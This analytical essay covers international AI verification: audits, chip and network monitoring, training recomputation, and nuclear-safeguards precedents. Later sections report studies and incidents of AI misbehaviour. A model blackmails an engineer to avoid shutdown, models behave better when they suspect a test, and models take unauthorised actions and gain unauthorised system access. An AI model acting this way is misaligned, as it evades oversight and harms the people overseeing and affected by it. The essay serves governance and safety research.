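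The United States has one way to check Chinese models without China's consent. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI can download and test them, as it did with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. JBizNews reports that CAISI found the DeepSeek model behind American models in security, efficiency and accuracy. Like satellite monitoring, testing open weights does not require the other side to let inspectors in, but it is also limited in what it can show. Testers can examine the model that a company released, but they learn little about how the company trained it and nothing about stronger models it keeps to itself. Chinese testers can examine even less, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private.

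## Proposals and pilots for building AI verification in stages

The European AI Office can demand access to a model because its developer wants to sell it in Europe. No state today has the rights and equipment it would need to check a rival power's laboratories. Several groups have published plans for building up to such checks in stages. Some plans would begin with institutions, others with audits of companies or with AI chips.

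### Plans that begin with institutions

Belfield's route to an international AI agency has five steps. Governments first run evaluations of frontier models, and then link their AI institutes in a network. Third, the international AI summits develop safeguards. The agency then monitors whether states comply with those safeguards, and finally tries out audits and inspections of data centres. Institutes with testing experience should be better at proposing safeguards, and the agency needs safeguards before it can monitor compliance.

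The first two steps have largely happened, since government institutes now test models and compare their methods. The next step would require rivals to commit themselves, but the United States and China have not agreed on any safeguards for an agency to monitor.

Belfield expects rules within each country to tighten along a similar path. A government might first require notice of a large training run, later a risk assessment, and eventually its own approval before the run starts. Data-centre owners might go from reporting their largest sites to filing regular usage reports, which inspectors would compare with the chips on site. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

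Belfield expects pressure to close loopholes. That pressure could come from competition, because a company that already reports its computing has a reason to want foreign rivals to report theirs too. The company could also lobby against the reporting requirement at home.

Access to chips would provide a stronger incentive. Belfield proposes that states without a certified regulatory system should not be able to import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear equipment. Reactor exporters had similar leverage in the 1960s. Control over chips would do little to bind the United States, whose companies design leading AI chips, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

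Krawec compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and rates a database of public information, such as research papers, patents and chip shipments, as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a middle rating, and lists of all the hardware in a data centre get a low one because a central body would need the power to demand them. The most feasible tools therefore require the least from developers. A database might expose a false declaration, but building one would not give anyone practice in hosting inspectors.

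In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose continuous monitoring as the main check, with inspections as a backstop. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus any information companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites if something looked odd. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. They think this matters because states have not formally challenged violators backed by a great power.

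The proposal draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures show what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked. Electricity data can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that AI changes so fast that inspection rules would need continuous revision, and that an inspector on $80,000 to $130,000 a year could earn several times as much in the industry.

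### Plans that begin with audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | What auditors would get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of testing through an interface, plus the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
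| 2 | Months of work with sampled logs, computing records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring over several years, with access to every model and decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new forms of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

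The two later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon after the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think cooperation between the United States and China may ultimately need level 4, which they considered infeasible at the time.

A company could move from level 1 to level 2 mainly by showing the auditors more. Experience would help, since both sides would learn how to protect trade secrets and which records are useful. Level 4 also requires equipment that can withstand a state trying to cheat, which more interviews will not produce. The audit plan therefore supports the claim that weak early verification can lead to stronger checks at the lower levels, but reaching level 4 needs a separate research programme.

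Brundage and colleagues also argue that early norms about access will affect what later regulators can realistically demand. This could work against stronger checks. Companies that get used to a few weeks of testing through an interface may treat that as the limit, much as states in 1971 used their experience of inspections to restrict where inspectors could go.

### Plans that begin with hardware

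According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to check both that each declared use of AI chips is what the owner says it is and that nobody is using chips secretly. Nuclear inspectors faced both tasks and for decades concentrated on declared material.

For AI, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the cables between chips
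- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could start using the last three layers with relatively little preparation, although it is unclear how well these would work against a determined government. The hardware layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and starting with whistleblowers would not speed up that research.

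Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They think states could not yet verify one that regulates what data centres compute, but expect this to become possible within about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special verification devices in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where a verifier could process confidential data without seeing it. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, so the devices would have to go into smaller data centres as well as the largest ones.

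In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for these visits, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

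Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they could not efficiently contribute to a large training run elsewhere. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors had access to the site.

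Krawec's low rating for hardware inventories is compatible with this view, because the obstacle she describes is the lack of a body with authority. Engineers can already count chips, but governments have not agreed to let foreigners do it. Access also puts a data centre's valuable secrets at risk, and the less a verifier can rely on technology, the more its staff may need to see.

In a paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verification. An audit would seem to count as oversight, a record that someone can test mathematically as proof, and a sensor in a data centre as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others. States could therefore develop all three at once,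 instead of waiting for audits to lead to sensors.

### One claim, checked in four ways

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a post by the hardware engineering company Amodo, gives an example of a claim that outsiders might check. In the example, a developer says it trained a model with the code and data that two states had agreed on.

The weakest check is a signed declaration. The developer computes a hash, or mathematical fingerprint, of the code and data, and signs a statement that it used exactly these files. The states need only agree on the files and on a way to check signatures. They would catch a developer that had used the wrong version by mistake and declared it honestly. If a whistleblower later exposed a lie, they could hold the developer to its signed statement. They could not detect the lie from the declaration alone, and the United Nations says more generally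 that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

Next, auditors could compare the declaration with company documents, including training settings, computing records and data logs, and interview the engineers. This requires a right of access, trained auditors and a secure place to work, but no new devices. A level 2 audit, on Brundage and colleagues' scale, can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but it assumes that the company is not deceiving the auditors. A company that used undeclared data and forged consistent records could pass.

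Sealed logs make records much harder to rewrite later. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes devices that tap the network cables in a data centre and compute hashes of the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic. If the developer changes a stored record, it will no longer match its hash. Engineers must install the taps before training starts, and people or cameras must watch them to prevent tampering. Cankaya wants a system that fits existing hardware, takes weeks or months to deploy and adds less than 10 per cent to the cost, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

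*AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a simpler kind of sealed record. Its platform runs a training job and produces a signed list of its inputs and outputs, with hashes that anyone can check. So far the platform has handled only fairly simple tasks with tables and images, not the training of a frontier model.

A seal shows only that nobody has changed a log since it was created. If the developer's own software writes the log, the log could be false from the start. Taps help because they record the data the chips exchanged, but the verifier still has to work out what the data means.

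The strongest of the four checks is to recompute parts of the training run. Training consists of many small updates to a model's weights, and the developer saves the weights at intervals. The verifier chooses a saved point at random, repeats the next updates with the agreed code and data, and compares the result with the next saved point. If the developer used different code or data between those points, the results should not match.

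If the developer cheated in a fraction *f* of the stretches and the verifier recomputes *n* of them at random, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the developer cheats in 1 per cent of the run, 300 samples give the verifier about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. If it cheats in 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 samples to bring it back to 95 per cent. The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false stretch it samples and that the developer can't predict which stretches the verifier will choose. The developer must therefore seal its records before the verifier chooses.

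A modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat in secret if the probability of detection times the loss from exposure is greater than its expected gain. But a short stretch of training could be very valuable to a cheat if it gave the model a dangerous skill.

For this check, the verifier needs the taps, the saved weights and a secure group of computers that the developer trusts not to leak them. Different chips also produce slightly different numerical results, so the recomputation method for fine-tuning and use of a model in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts results within a set tolerance. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult in training systems built for speed, and the cryptographic proofs that could replace it still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Baker and colleagues add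 that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial recomputation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies this family of methods as still requiring research and development.

Recomputation also covers only the run the developer recorded. The developer could train the finished model further on other chips, so the verifier would have to account for those chips too.

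Even a perfect recomputation would only show that the developer had followed the agreed training procedure. If the agreed data taught a model to behave well only when it suspected a test, the verifier would reproduce that flaw exactly and report full compliance. Some technical proposals deliberately leave the choice of rules to others. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) designs a gateway for recording data-centre traffic but does not consider which workloads states should allow.

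The records could still help researchers improve safety procedures. If a model turned out to be dangerous, they could search a reliable log of its training for the cause, and might learn which procedures work. A signed declaration would give them much less information.

### What engineers have built so far

Most of this equipment is still in design or early prototyping. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification methods. Amodo says that the red team has authority over the test plan and that the published results include failures.

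Brundage and colleagues mention another trial, in which Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used secure areas of NVIDIA chips to run an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets. The trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current supplied to a chip would reveal hidden training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200, also hosted by Amodo. The verifier first records the current during permitted work, such as answering queries, and software then flags anything that looks different. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

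Two earlier studies trained their software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that they reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but that detection in one of them fell to 43 per cent against a disguise missing from its examples. Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating, but it needs a sound reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

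Inspectors would therefore need access to the operator's chips, and confidence in what the chips were doing, before monitoring began. This gives limited support to the build-up claim, since an early visit could produce a reference recording that makes later remote monitoring possible. But if that visit were careless, inspectors could trust a bad recording for years.

The experiment also used only one chip, far fewer than a data centre has, and a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure comes from a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different, and inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for patterns across many chips.

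Some false alarms will remain, as they do in nuclear accounting. Cankaya warns that a cheat could blame a real alarm on faulty equipment, and that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm and how much the operator must reveal.

### Early tools and early obligations

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling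 the pace of AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not yet ask governments to slow AI or inspect anyone.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million, so most independent researchers cannot afford realistic tests. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to set up a consortium that would fund research, arrange access to test hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

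IFP also proposes a contest in which teams run AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would give researchers a set of known violations for testing their methods, which nuclear inspectors rarely had. IFP also recommends a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to monitor nuclear tests.

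None of this requires a company to follow a particular safety procedure. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing a sudden acceleration in AI progress, but says it is not recommending that the government and companies commit to carrying them out.

Building tools early leaves more room for revision than enforcing weak procedures early. When the test-ban seismologists found a better arrangement, they could change their design without renegotiating anyone's duties, because no treaty yet required any state to send data. A law that requires an unvalidated safety test is harder to change, and companies may organise their work around passing it. But having a tool does not give a verifier the right to use it, so a good network tap is useless to a foreign verifier if the data centre's owner refuses to install it.

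IFP expects better verification tools to make more agreements possible. It thinks reliable agreements today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres, whereas better technology could let states limit only the most dangerous work. This argument does not depend on the claim that weak early verification leads to stronger checks.

Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), recommends both policies: inspection methods that protect secrets, and an initial, incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let states close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. The second recommendation does rely on the build-up claim. States would have to accept some obligations early, even if these fell well short of full inspection.

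Some obligations are hard to postpone because the evidence will not be there later. Nobody can recompute a training run if the developer has discarded the saved weights and the record of which data it used. Chips sold before a register existed may be hard to trace, and Scher and Thiergart list chip tracking among the tasks that must start early.

States could require developers to keep sealed records that verifiers could open only if a later agreement allowed it. This would preserve evidence without forcing anyone to follow an unvalidated safety procedure. But the files would be large and attractive to thieves, and a developer might object that it could not know who would eventually read them.

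Who builds the tools also affects whether both sides trust them. Americans would lead IFP's consortium, whereas the seismologists' group included Soviet scientists. IFP's report also recommends tighter controls on chip exports and better intelligence on foreign AI, so Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device from the consortium. IFP also suggests using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to conduct research that both countries trust. Cankaya's design tries to reduce the problem by having each side use chips made in its own country and compare the results. A government can still use a tool that only its own side trusts to regulate companies at home, but the tool will not settle a dispute between rivals.

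## Whether the nuclear record supports starting AI verification with weak checks

Most of the weak nuclear checks grew stronger in some respect, though this often took decades and sometimes didn't last. The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act, the clearest case so far of a voluntary AI check becoming compulsory.

| Case | Weak at the start | What grew | Time | What set off the growth | What states lost or never gained |
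|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific safeguards, 1961–1968 | Small reactors only | Coverage of large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel plants | 7 years | More nuclear programmes and pressure from exporters | A right to inspect plants that no agreement named |
| Comprehensive safeguards, 1965–1971 | Named facilities and materials only | Coverage of all peaceful nuclear material | 6 years | The NPT | Free movement inside plants |
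| Additional Protocol, 1971–1997 | Routine access only to agreed points | Wider declarations and access | 26 years | Iraq and North Korea | A rule that binds every state |
| Small quantities protocol, 1974–2005 | No initial report, no inspections | Both, in a corrected text | 31 years | A report by IAEA staff | Acceptance by the 13 states still on the old text in 2025 |
| Iran, 2003–2015 | Access that Iran could withdraw | Visits to centrifuge workshops | 12 years | An offer of sanctions relief | Nearly all access, by 2026 |
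| Test monitoring, 1976–1996 | Design work with no treaty to verify | A treaty, and later 307 certified facilities | 20 years | Political change in Moscow and Washington | On-site inspections |
| US–Soviet missile treaties, 1972–1987 | Satellites only | Inspectors at bases and factories | 15 years | Gorbachev's change of policy | The treaties themselves, the last in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, 2025–2026 | Voluntary dialogue | Power to demand documents and access to models | 1 year | A date that legislators set in 2024 | Clear rights over models still in development |

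In most of these cases, the pressure for stronger checks came from outside the inspection system. The exceptions are the small quantities protocol, in which IAEA staff found a flaw and proposed a remedy, and the AI Act, in which European legislators set the date for stronger powers before the weaker stage had begun.

Inspectors' access could also shrink after it had grown. Iran and the two superpowers once gave inspectors some of the deepest access in the table and have since withdrawn nearly all of it.

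### Access, institutions and habits

Early access led to more access in the 1960s, when the IAEA extended its rules from small reactors to larger ones without reopening the debate over whether to allow inspections. The 1988 inspections likewise prepared the way for START I, although they were demanding from the beginning. In 1971, however, states used their experience of inspections to restrict where inspectors could go, and Iran later withdrew access it had granted provisionally. Limited access seems to expand mainly where the agreement is binding and someone with leverage, such as an exporter, wants more.

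Institutions have the best record, but they sped up change once states wanted it and did little to create that demand. The IAEA had a team in Iraq within six weeks, and the test-ban negotiators of 1994 had a design that seismologists had already tried out. The United States built a missile inspectorate from nothing in less than six months, but it could recruit linguists, attachés and missile officers. AI has no comparable pool of recruits, since by some counts barely 50 people work on technical verification. Training people early is therefore probably more useful in AI than it was in missile control.

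An institution also has to keep the people it trains. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the international chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, limits staff to seven years and so keeps losing experienced inspectors. An AI inspectorate could lose them sooner, because companies pay much more.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models for three years and is now trying to turn that experience into rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposes working with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards. It is too early to know whether any of these practices will.

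The evidence for habits is the thinnest. Fifteen years of satellite monitoring did not accustom the Soviet Union to hosting inspectors. At the IAEA, two decades of routine visits to declared plants made a special inspection look like an accusation, so a habit of easy checks can make a harder one more awkward. But habits do seem to affect the form of later rules. The California and New York AI laws, for example, require documents that developers were already publishing.

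### How the choice of cases affects the answer

People mostly study nuclear regimes that survived. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which discuss the IAEA as a model. Hatz also repeats a warning from that literature that there has been only one nuclear history, and that the surviving record of it may be biased.

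Looking only at nuclear safeguards leaves out the less encouraging case of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, a weak procedural check like those some people now propose for AI. Many members have never reported regularly, and talks on a binding inspection protocol collapsed in 2001.

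The larger datasets do not remove the bias. All 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined had some compliance mechanism, so their dataset leaves out agreements whose parties gave up on checking. Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements on their design, not on how their checks changed over time. A fairer test would list every weak check when it began and count how many were stronger ten or twenty years later.

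Some of the bias in the nuclear record can make weak safeguards look less effective than they were. Iraq's hidden programme is well known, but a government that decided against a bomb because inspectors were already visiting would leave little evidence of that decision. Weak safeguards may therefore have prevented more than historians can see. That would be a good reason to have weak checks, but it would not show that they lead to stronger ones.

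### Whether AI procedures measure the right thing

In the nuclear cases, verification nearly always grew by gaining coverage or access. Measurements improved too. Seismologists learned to correct their yield estimates for the rock under Kazakhstan, and arms control inspectors moved from counting launchers to checking how many warheads a missile carried. But it was already clear that yields and warheads mattered. With AI, researchers are still trying to find out which training procedures make a model safe and which tests would reveal that it is unsafe.

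Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a clear example of how a procedure can mislead. They tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, but a first attempt reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent.

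However, this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. An inspector who confirmed that Anthropic had done the training and then reran the test would have reported success.

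The researchers did find that training carried over better when they used conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. This training matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better in a broader assessment. But when they skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. Both versions would satisfy a treaty that required "training on ethical advice".

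Earlier stages of training also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can undergo identical alignment fine-tuning (the late stage of training meant to shape a model's values) and end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. A check of the late stage alone would show no difference between them.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In the team's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less information for anyone who reads that reasoning.

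A model may also behave differently because it detects signs of a test. Sonnet 4.5 at first scored 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers then partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the suppression was incomplete.

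Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Such suspicion need not change what a model does, but in Anthropic's audits it appeared to influence a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for reporting neither the size nor the direction of the effect.

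The error in a model's test score could go in either direction. The model may behave better in a test than in real use in order to pass, or worse if it treats the people in the test as imaginary. When a plant's plutonium accounts are uncertain by 1 per cent, inspectors can work out how large a theft might go unnoticed. They could not make a similar estimate from a test score whose error is unknown in both size and direction.

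AI measurements can also become less reliable over time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent, and find that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. Nuclear inspectors had to cope with bigger plants, but a gram of plutonium did not become harder to recognise between 1961 and 1990.

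Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove a negative about a whole country either, but they can measure the material in front of them without needing to match the skill of the people who made it.

On the other side, there is evidence that researchers can already validate some procedures, at least for failures they know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each training run took only about half an hour on one chip, so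 the results are far from showing that the methods would work on frontier models. It would be harder still to show that they work on failures nobody has thought to test for.

### Whether checking could produce the missing evidence

A supporter of early checks could reply that if inspectors record what each developer did and what its models later did, they should eventually learn which procedures work.

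Counting incidents alone would take too long. Suppose a fifth of the models trained without some procedure cause a serious incident within a year, compared with a tenth of those trained with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 200 models in each group, far more than the leading companies release in a year. And if a treaty made every developer follow the procedure, there would be no models trained without it to use for comparison.

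Researchers could count minor misbehaviour, which is much more common, but they would then have to assume that procedures which prevent small failures also prevent large ones.

Controlled experiments are quicker. Kutasov and colleagues learned that the rewriting step mattered by training models with and without it. They could not have learned this by confirming that a developer had followed the procedure. A government that wants validated procedures could require developers to run such comparisons on smaller models and let someone else choose the final test. Researchers could also plant a known flaw in a model and see whether evaluators find it, much as the 1988 joint experiment gave each side an explosion of known size. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

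Real incidents can also be used to check the tests. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during a British test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A safety test that relied on asking it would have missed the problem. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

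Procedural checks could give such research a reliable record of how each model was trained and tested. The research would also need experiments and an independent measure of the outcome, which the checks would not provide. Unless a weak initial agreement funded those separately, inspectors might collect twenty years of compliance records without learning whether the procedures worked.

### Whether growth would be too slow, or need a disaster

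Thirty-two years passed between INFCIRC/66 and the Additional Protocol. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the same interval would cover 16 to 64 cycles. They contrast this with chemical weapons, which have changed so little that the inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

The best reply is that states did not try to strengthen safeguards for most of those 32 years. Once they wanted stronger ones, they had the first improvements within a year and the protocol within six. The AI Office went from voluntary dialogue to compulsory powers in one year. UK AISI tightened its testing about two months after the July incident.

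Equipment takes longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. After those five and a half to eight years, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and control over the supply may be weaker. This is a reason to begin the engineering now, but that work does not depend on whether states adopt weak procedural checks.

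Nuclear safeguards also needed a crisis to grow, and a crisis in AI may not leave time to react. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, but an AI system could do irreversible harm before governments realised that their checks had failed.

Supporters can answer that AI has already produced smaller shocks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. These incidents widened outsiders' access without a catastrophe. Some of the growth in nuclear checks during the 1960s, and the repair of the small quantities protocol, needed no shock. Counting on an early warning would still be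 unwise, and Committee 25 failed even though it had one.

### Whether early limits and false assurance do lasting harm

The limits that states wrote into the 1971 model agreement still restrict routine inspections. Early AI checks could set similarly lasting limits, because the first outsiders to carry them out often have to accept whatever terms a company offers.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an example. The reviewers say they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

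So early terms need not last. But this arrangement was between a company and a single reviewer, and either could renegotiate it quickly. A treaty limit is harder to remove once dozens of states rely on it. Private terms are less secure, though, because a company can narrow them as easily as it widened them.

The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. If a government announces that a model has passed its checks, customers may trust the model more and legislators may see less need for better tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly warns that policies which ignore deliberate evasion can create a false sense of security that delays more robust alternatives.

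Inspectors can reduce this harm by reporting only what they have confirmed. They could say that a developer ran a certain test, without saying that the model is safe. The IAEA did something similar for states on the old small quantities protocol, but only after years of drawing favourable conclusions about them. Busy politicians may also miss careful wording.

A compulsory test may also become less accurate. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. If a treaty required every model to pass a particular test, developers would have a strong reason to train on similar cases, and even an honest developer might do so believing that it was fixing the problem. Inspectors would then learn less from the test each year, even as the pass rate rose. Routine nuclear accounting had no comparable problem,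 because practising for an inspection could not replace missing plutonium. The best defence is to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which requires more independence and skill than a simple procedural check.

### Shallow agreements

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a good compliance record under a shallow agreement is little evidence of whether deeper rules would hold. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. States easily comply with a shallow agreement because it requires little change. A deeper one gives them more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

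The theory fits much of today's AI governance. If every developer publishes the safety framework that California requires, this will mostly confirm that they were willing to do so before the law. It would be much more informative if a developer delayed a profitable model because a check went badly.

The theory fits the nuclear record less neatly. The item-specific safeguards of 1961 required little change from states that did not want to build a bomb, yet they gave the IAEA skills that it later used under more demanding agreements. The theory undermines the idea that compliance builds trust more than it undermines the idea that institutions build competence.

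Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a regime can become deeper if it begins with a few states that strongly favour cooperation and admits others later.

Suppose, for example, that seven states prefer inspections of strictness 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all seven join at once and decide by majority vote, they will settle on 4, the middle state's preference. If the first three begin alone, they will choose 8 by the same rule. The others can then join at that level when they want to, and if changing the rules requires a large majority, newcomers cannot easily weaken them.

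A few governments could begin with strict checks on one another instead of weak checks on everyone. For example, the AI institutes of friendly countries could give one another's inspectors real access to developers, and later offer the same terms to other countries.

The most capable models come from companies in the United States, and the best open-weight ones from China. A club without one of these countries could develop good methods but could not verify compliance between the two rivals that matter most. China might also reject rules it had no part in writing, so settling everything without it could make it harder for China to join later. For these two countries, a joint trial with equal rights, like the one in 1988, looks more promising than an invitation to join a finished regime.

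### What even a strong inspectorate could not settle

The build-up claim assumes that strong verification would be worth waiting for. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports an international inspectorate but doubts that it would be enough. The inspectorate would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about facts. Brundage thinks access could be easier to arrange than in the nuclear case, because one company, TSMC, dominates advanced chipmaking and another, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment. But Iran was bombed even though the IAEA largely had both access and credibility, and few people doubted its main findings about the country.

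Part of the trouble is what Brundage calls the last mile. Inspectors could verify how much uranium Iran enriched, but not whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. They might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

AI may also leave less time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other states would have time to act. Brundage thinks that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or seconds, although nobody knows yet. Trustworthy AI auditors might keep up, but relying on them would again raise the question of how to validate an AI system.

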